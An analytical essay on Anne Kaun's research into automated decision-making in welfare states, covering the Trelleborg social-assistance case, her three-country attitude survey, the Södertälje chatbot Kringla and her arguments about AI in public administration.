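### Did the dispute make automation ordinary?

Kaun interprets the case as an example of mundanisation, the ethnologist Robert Willim's term for how people make a complex technology part of everyday life by finding a simple understanding of it and ignoring the rest. She uses the term to describe how automated decisions become an ordinary part of public services. She argues that the legal disputes were part of this process because everyone involved had to define the system. The municipality called it decision support, Ramel treated it as code, and the union treated it as a decision tree and a set of screens. When a court applies the same rules to a program as to letters and minutes, the program becomes an ordinary government record.

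The project leader told Kaun that the main question in social assistance was whether the applicant was available for work. An official decided that, so the project leader did not consider the decisions fully automated. Vinge and the union's chair, Heike Erkers, wrote in a newspaper in January 2020 that the "robot" was acting illegally, because the municipality's rules on who may take decisions did not provide for it. If the project leader was right, Trelleborg had a defence against this charge.

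The best evidence of mundanisation comes from inside the office. Early in the project, a group of staff drew the algorithm on a flip chart, each adding a part, and their head of administration named it Ernst. By October 2018, when Kaun interviewed two of the staff, they had dropped the name and taught themselves to say "automated handling". They told her that many applicants noticed only that decisions came faster.

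But all this happened about a year before Ramel asked for the code, so the court case cannot have caused it. If anything, the case had the opposite effect, because it drew attention to a system that people had begun to take for granted. Kaun says that such conflicts make a technology visible before it fades into the background. Her concept therefore covers both getting used to a technology and fighting over it, which makes it hard to say what would count as evidence against the concept.

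The case supports the view that automated decisions also became contestable, though only in a limited sense. A journalist and a union official forced Trelleborg municipality to hand over material it had wanted to keep secret, but they did not contest the decisions themselves. Both had professional reasons to persist for months, and neither was an applicant. The court did not rule on whether the municipality was allowed to let software decide, and neither case overturned a refusal of assistance.

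The model spread slowly. By the end of 2019, 17 municipalities had automated the handling of social assistance and more than a hundred planned to, according to Score (2021), a research centre in Stockholm. In most of the 17, the software only proposed decisions. Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues (2024), in *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd*, put the share of municipalities using robotic process automation for social assistance at around 10 per cent, or about 29 of Sweden's 290. Kaun's 2026 essay describes the model as in use all over the country, but by these figures most municipalities did not use it. The controversy may have put some of them off, though cost and technical difficulty could also explain the slow spread. The system had become ordinary for the staff who used it every day, though people with the time and knowledge to challenge it could do so.

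### From one town to a research programme

Kaun's own study did not include applicants either. She interviewed municipal staff and Vinge, and read court documents and news reports, but did not talk to anyone who lived on the payments. Most of the grants she then won were for research that included citizens.

The first grant, in 2020, funded a network rather than a study. Södertörn University's *Swedish Network on Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector* describes three workshops over two years, funded by the Swedish Foundation for Humanities and Social Sciences. They brought together researchers and practitioners who were already working on the subject separately to consider what happens to democratic institutions when authorities adopt automation to save money and effort.

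The Baltic Sea project followed in 2021, funded by the Foundation for Baltic and East European Studies. It compares Germany, Sweden and Estonia, the country Kaun had studied for her dissertation. Södertörn University's *Automating Welfare in the Baltic Sea Region* lists policy analysis, fieldwork inside organisations, surveys and interviews among the project's methods. The project aims to find out whether automation affects trust, civic participation and democracy.

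The three countries represent different types of welfare state and different stages of automation. This gives a broad picture, but it makes it hard to tell what causes any differences between them. If Estonians trust automated decisions more than Germans do, the reason could be their longer experience with digital government, their welfare system or something else. The project also starts from the premise that trust in democracy is shrinking, whereas Kaun told the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation that Swedes' trust in their authorities is strong by international standards. Both can be true, since people may trust the tax office but not their politicians, so the surveys need separate questions about each.

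The Wallenberg fellowship, which has funded her work since 2023, is broader and covers the companies behind the digital systems in schools, healthcare and social services, as well as citizens' attitudes to digital welfare. Kaun wanted to find out, for instance, what data a chatbot conversation generates and whether companies get access to it. She also planned workshops where people could try out and discuss the technology, and guidelines for decision-makers on where automation helps and where it could damage trust.

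The European project Automating Welfare began in 2022 and studies how automation affects people's lives and democracy. In *Crosscurrents*, Kaun, Lomborg and colleagues (2023) propose studying this through the capabilities approach, which judges a society by what people are actually able to do and be. By that standard, a faster decision on social assistance is an improvement only if it helps the applicant live a better life. Researchers can apply this test only by asking the people who receive the decisions.

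## What has she found about citizens, and what does she say about AI in government?

Kaun's first large survey about automation ran from 18 October to 9 November 2021. The research company Kantar Sifo surveyed 4,501 people aged 18 to 75 online for her and her colleagues: 1,500 in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden. She analysed the answers mainly with Anu Masso of Tallinn University of Technology and Anders Olof Larsson of Kristiania University College in Norway. Their articles from 2023 and 2024 and the book Kaun and Masso published in 2025 all use this survey, so their findings do not independently confirm one another.

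### Three scenarios in three countries

*Automation scenarios* (Kaun, Larsson and Masso, 2024) describes three invented cases, because automated decision-making is hard to judge in the abstract and only a minority of people know that authorities use it. In the first, an employment service scores unemployed people using a 20-item questionnaire and sorts them into groups that get different training and support. In the second, software estimates a child's risk of harm at home from data such as the family's history, income and neighbourhood, and the score can trigger a home visit. In the third, the police automatically stop, search and question anyone whom facial recognition matches to a database, although the system makes many false matches.

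Respondents rated three statements about each case, for example on whether the system was efficient or just. The averages are on a scale from 1 to 4, where a higher number means a more positive attitude.

| Scenario | Estonia | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting job seekers | 2.27 | 2.47 | 2.35 |
| Predicting harm to children | 2.85 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| Facial recognition by police | 2.83 | 2.71 | 2.67 |

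Each country was the most positive about one scenario, but the differences are small. Country accounted for roughly 3 per cent of the variation in answers about job seekers and 1 per cent in the other two cases. The purpose of the software seems to have mattered more. In all three countries, the average for sorting job seekers fell below the midpoint of 2.5, while the other two averages were above it. (The statements differed between scenarios, so this comparison is approximate.)

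Kaun, Larsson and Masso attribute the national differences to the countries' welfare traditions. They suggest that Germans associate automation with surveillance and so prefer it in the least invasive case, the employment service. But Germans liked that case least of the three, though they disliked it less than Estonians and Swedes did. They say Estonians' support for facial recognition reflects the importance of digital government to the national identity. That doesn't explain why Estonians were the most negative about automating employment services.

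In all three countries, people with more education were more sceptical about systems that sort job seekers, yet in Germany and Sweden they were more positive about facial recognition. The team suspects this is because educated people do not expect the police to stop them by mistake. The survey cannot confirm this, but if it is true, some of the support for such systems comes from people who do not expect to suffer from their errors.

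People who trusted institutions such as parliament, the police and the courts tended to be more negative about the scenarios. However, the analysis controlled for how suitable people thought automation was for public services in general. If trust makes people see automation as more suitable, controlling for that view removes this positive effect, and the remaining association can be negative. The result therefore does not show that people who trust institutions are harder to persuade to accept automation.

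### What people knew about their rights

The team's main article, from 2023, compared the countries on more general questions. An awareness score measured how well people knew their rights over the data they provide for automated decisions. A suitability score measured whether they thought automation suited six areas, including schools, health care and municipal administration.

Summaries of the results differ. According to Södertörn's press release on the science news service idw, Estonians and Swedes were more positive about automation than Germans, possibly because of differences in culture and in trust in authorities. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that trust and awareness were highest in Germany, followed by Estonia and then Sweden, and that perceived risk was highest in Sweden. Both could be right if they refer to different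 questions, but the scenario averages don't support either as a general ranking.

It is clearer that people generally did not know their rights. Kaun told idw that automation can save money but can also make decisions less transparent and reduce demands for accountability. She and her colleagues wanted authorities to inform citizens and let them influence how systems are designed and introduced.

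The respondents also rated the importance of fifteen values that AI guidelines and research often mention. They considered nearly all of them important, but put security, accountability and privacy near the top and efficiency near the bottom. Authorities that justify automation mainly by its efficiency are therefore appealing to a value that respondents ranked low.

The survey has two limits that matter for Kaun's later work. It took place a year before ChatGPT appeared, so its results don't cover opinions of generative AI, models that produce text, images or other content from statistical patterns in training data. It also used online panels, and only 15 to 17 per cent of the people invited took part. People who cannot fill in an online form are unlikely to join an online panel, so the survey probably missed many of those who find digital welfare hardest to use.

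Kaun learned more about these people by studying the staff who help them. She studied public libraries with the media scholar Michael Forsman, and welfare service centres, where people can get help with several state agencies in one place, with Agnes Liminga. Librarians and service staff help visitors log in, find the right form and understand what an authority requires of them. Kaun calls this digital care work. When an authority replaces a counter with a website, some of the work moves to a library, and a calculation of the authority's savings can easily leave it out.

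### The data welfare state

Such hidden costs are one reason Masso and Kaun (2025), presenting *The Data Welfare State* at a conference, doubted that automation is as efficient as its supporters promise. They use the book's title to mean a welfare state whose governance is closely tied to data-based automation. The book covers the shared history of welfare and computing, how automated services become ordinary, and citizens' attitudes and resistance. Assem Hemmat (2025) notes in *Book review* that each chapter opens with a short story about citizens or caseworkers dealing with an algorithmic system. Kaun and Masso use the survey to distinguish types of citizen, such as "informed sceptics" and "advocates of efficiency".

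They conclude that data welfare requires real welfare, a focus on people, and public data infrastructures. The first condition implies that software cannot make up for missing benefits or services. Kaun explained the other two in a 2025 book chapter. She argued that authorities should start from what people need instead of looking for problems that an available technology could solve. She also argued that public bodies should own, maintain and develop the infrastructure, from cables to cloud services, and reconsider their dependence on companies such as Microsoft. People who dislike how the welfare state treats their data cannot opt out of it the way they could leave a social media platform.

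The ownership condition is sensible but not sufficient. Trelleborg owned the code for its social assistance software. This helped a journalist obtain the code in court, but the municipality had still tried to keep it secret.

Assem Hemmat, a doctoral student at Mid Sweden University, thought the book ambitious and detailed but objected that it repeatedly substitutes one thing for another. First, he says, Kaun and Masso blur automation, datafication, digitalisation and computation. This criticism is fair, and it matters in practice because an authority has to check different kinds of system in different ways. A program that applies fixed rules to an application needs little data about other people, and it can be wrong because someone misread the law. A risk score depends on data about thousands of other people, and can be wrong because past decisions were biased.

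Assem Hemmat also argues that much of the evidence comes from pilots and unfinished projects, so the book describes a "labified" welfare state, one run as a laboratory, rather than a fully operating data welfare state. This is only partly right, because Swedish agencies have automated large numbers of routine decisions for years, and those are not pilots. The objection applies much better to municipal AI. In her 2026 essay, Kaun cites a 2024 count of 1,008 AI-related initiatives in 263 of Sweden's 290 municipalities, but warns that these range from single training sessions to complex systems. She adds that many pilots are short-lived and that constant experimenting fits badly with democratic decisions, which need transparency and clear procedures.

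A third objection, from the reviewer Assem Hemmat, is that the book risks romanticising the welfare state before datafication. Hemmat thinks technology has often revealed old failures of bureaucracy rather than caused new ones. Kaun's survey cannot settle this because there is no earlier survey to compare it with. Three European countries also clearly cannot support the book's claim to global relevance, which Hemmat questions too.

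### A chatbot named Kringla

Kaun told the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation that she wondered whether Swedes' trust in authorities would change once they met chatbots instead of case managers. She and Maris Männiste studied one such chatbot, Kringla, in the municipality of Södertälje, near Stockholm. Their chapter appeared in *Algorithmic Rule*, edited by Vinge and Fjaestad (2025). Simon Vinge is the union economist who complained about Trelleborg, and Kaun had interviewed him for her study of that case. His union, Akademikerförbundet SSR, published the book with the think tank FEPS. This connection doesn't make the chapter unreliable, and Kaun and Männiste report the municipality's favourable view of its chatbot at length.

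Södertälje presents Kringla as an AI chatbot. The software analyses a question and matches it with answers that municipal staff have written, often links to the website. It does not learn from data. A user who asks why it is called Kringla gets an apology and a request to rephrase the question.

The chatbot had about 200 conversations a month, about 2 per cent of the municipality's total enquiries, compared with 1,800 emails and 7,500 phone calls. The unit manager was proud that 30 per cent of the conversations took place outside office hours, but that is only about 60 a month. Kaun and Männiste suspect that the main benefit may have been to make Södertälje look modern. But a specialist group spent only about two hours a week maintaining the chatbot. Chatbots can also matter much more on a larger scale. The chapter cites research on Norwegian welfare services, where they handled as many enquiries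 at busy times as 220 employees could.

The more important finding is that people using Kringla have to work out for themselves which category their problem belongs to, something a caseworker used to help with. They need to know the right keywords and which matters belong to the municipality rather than to a state agency. This is easy for people who already understand the bureaucracy, but not for those who need the most help. Männiste and Kaun expect that newer language models may reduce the problem, since they handle ordinary sentences better.

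### Is AI a better bureaucrat?

Kaun asks this question in the title of her 2026 essay. She begins with rule-based software such as Trelleborg's, which she thinks extends an old ideal of administration. The sociologist Max Weber regarded modern bureaucracy as the best form of administration because trained officials follow known rules, whatever their personal ties or politics. One official told Kaun that caseworkers should act like robots and treat everyone the same. Kaun objects that this comparison leaves out officials' training and professional values. She also notes that Weber himself saw that bureaucracies tend towards secrecy.

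She thinks generative AI may bring a different logic, because it works with probabilities instead of fixed rules. Following the media scholar Simone Natale, she calls this a "logic of illusion". A chatbot imitates human language, and users who cannot see how it produced an answer see it as intelligent. Talk of an AI revolution strengthens that impression. The technology has also become easier to use while its results have become harder to explain, which she calls a transparency paradox.

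Officials now use such tools too. The Swedish Public Employment Service introduced its own chatbot, Dolly, in 2025, and British ministries have tried one called Redbox. Kaun discusses a warning by the geographer Louise Amoore and her colleagues that people who are mainly good at writing prompts, the instructions users give a model, may replace officials who know a subject such as unemployment insurance.

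Her evidence about citizens comes from focus groups and interviews. People described the stress of having to write quickly and precisely to municipal and government chatbots, and some avoided chatbots altogether. One participant pleaded desperately for help when a chatbot gave no answer, and another got angry and swore at it. Several felt that authorities were using them to test unfinished products, and one said that nobody would buy a car that worked so badly.

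These complaints are convincing accounts of poor service but weak evidence about generative AI. Kaun and Männiste had reported a year earlier that most public-sector chatbots could only match questions to keywords. If participants had used chatbots like Kringla, they were frustrated because the software was too simple. One participant thought the chatbots improved by learning from people's cases, which took up users' time, but in Södertälje staff wrote and updated the answers. The idea of an illusion fits this misunderstanding rather well, but the misunderstanding came from how authorities and the media talk about AI and did not require generative AI.

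### How much of the illusion is left?

In Kaun's account of Natale, a machine's intelligence arises only because people believe in it, which is a stronger claim than that people overestimate AI. By late 2026 this view was no longer tenable. On 6 October 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to certain hard problems. The release included a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Lean's checks do not depend on whether anyone finds a proof impressive, so people's belief in the machine cannot explain the result.

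It is still true that applicants often cannot tell whether a fluent answer about housing benefit is right, because right and wrong answers look much the same. A model that can prove theorems may still lack the current local rules. But this weaker claim is about errors and misplaced trust, which an authority can measure and reduce, and they seem too ordinary to call a new bureaucratic logic.

Kaun's points about accountability do not depend on the illusion, and the cases she describes support them better than the chatbots do. Australia used its RoboDebt system to compare people's incomes with their benefits automatically, and told many that they owed the state money without giving them a way to appeal. A commission later found the system unlawful. RoboDebt made only a simple comparison of figures, so even software close to Weber's ideal can deprive people of a fair hearing.

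The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used an AI system to give risk scores to applications from parents who had stayed home with sick children. A high score could mean a longer wait and extra checks with an employer or preschool. In 2024 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* and the journalists' group Lighthouse Reports showed that women, and parents with a foreign background, little education or a low income, were more likely to get high scores, although they did not submit wrong information more often. The agency had refused to release the variables the model used. It stopped using the system in autumn 2025, when the data protection authority was about to start an investigation, which then never took place. The agency said new income checks had made the system unnecessary.

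Neither system was generative. With a more capable model, an applicant would still need to know why a decision was made, who is responsible for it and how to appeal. Better models might even make these questions harder to raise, since officials may stop checking software that is usually right.

Kaun ends with an artwork that shows why accuracy alone is not enough. The artist Verena Friedrich built a machine that lets visitors look at peas through a microscope and sort them into good and bad. Their choices train a program that then sorts peas automatically. After a busy day, Kaun could see no clear difference between the peas in the two buckets. The program can copy the visitors' judgements perfectly without there being a good reason for them. Welfare authorities face a similar problem when they train software on past decisions, although laws define who is entitled to what.

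### A political question

Kaun concludes that AI in government is a political project as well as an administrative one. People disagree about what AI can do and what it is for. Some get faster service, while others face discrimination, stricter checks and longer waits. She wants an open, inclusive and democratic discussion of its future, but she does not address the hardest part of that proposal, which is who should organise the discussion and what power it should have over an authority's decisions.

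As part of this argument, she discusses the 2023 open letter, coordinated by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a six-month pause in AI development. She describes it as possibly the greatest controversy about AI and says that its signatories wanted to prevent risks of human extinction. She reports that critics said the letter focused on long-term consequences when AI was already causing discrimination, environmental damage and poor working conditions for the people who label training data. She also reports that the sociologist Noortje Marres and her colleagues argued that the letter treated AI as a non-negotiable fact, without addressing what it is and what we need it for. They contrast this with earlier disputes over nuclear power and genetically modified food, in which the public could discuss a technology's value.

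Kaun clearly sympathises with Marres's criticism, since she too wants the public to discuss what AI is for. The criticism is somewhat unfair to the letter, because people who ask companies to stop developing a technology for six months do think its development is negotiable. Kaun does not say whether she would have supported a pause, or how likely she thinks AI is to cause human extinction.
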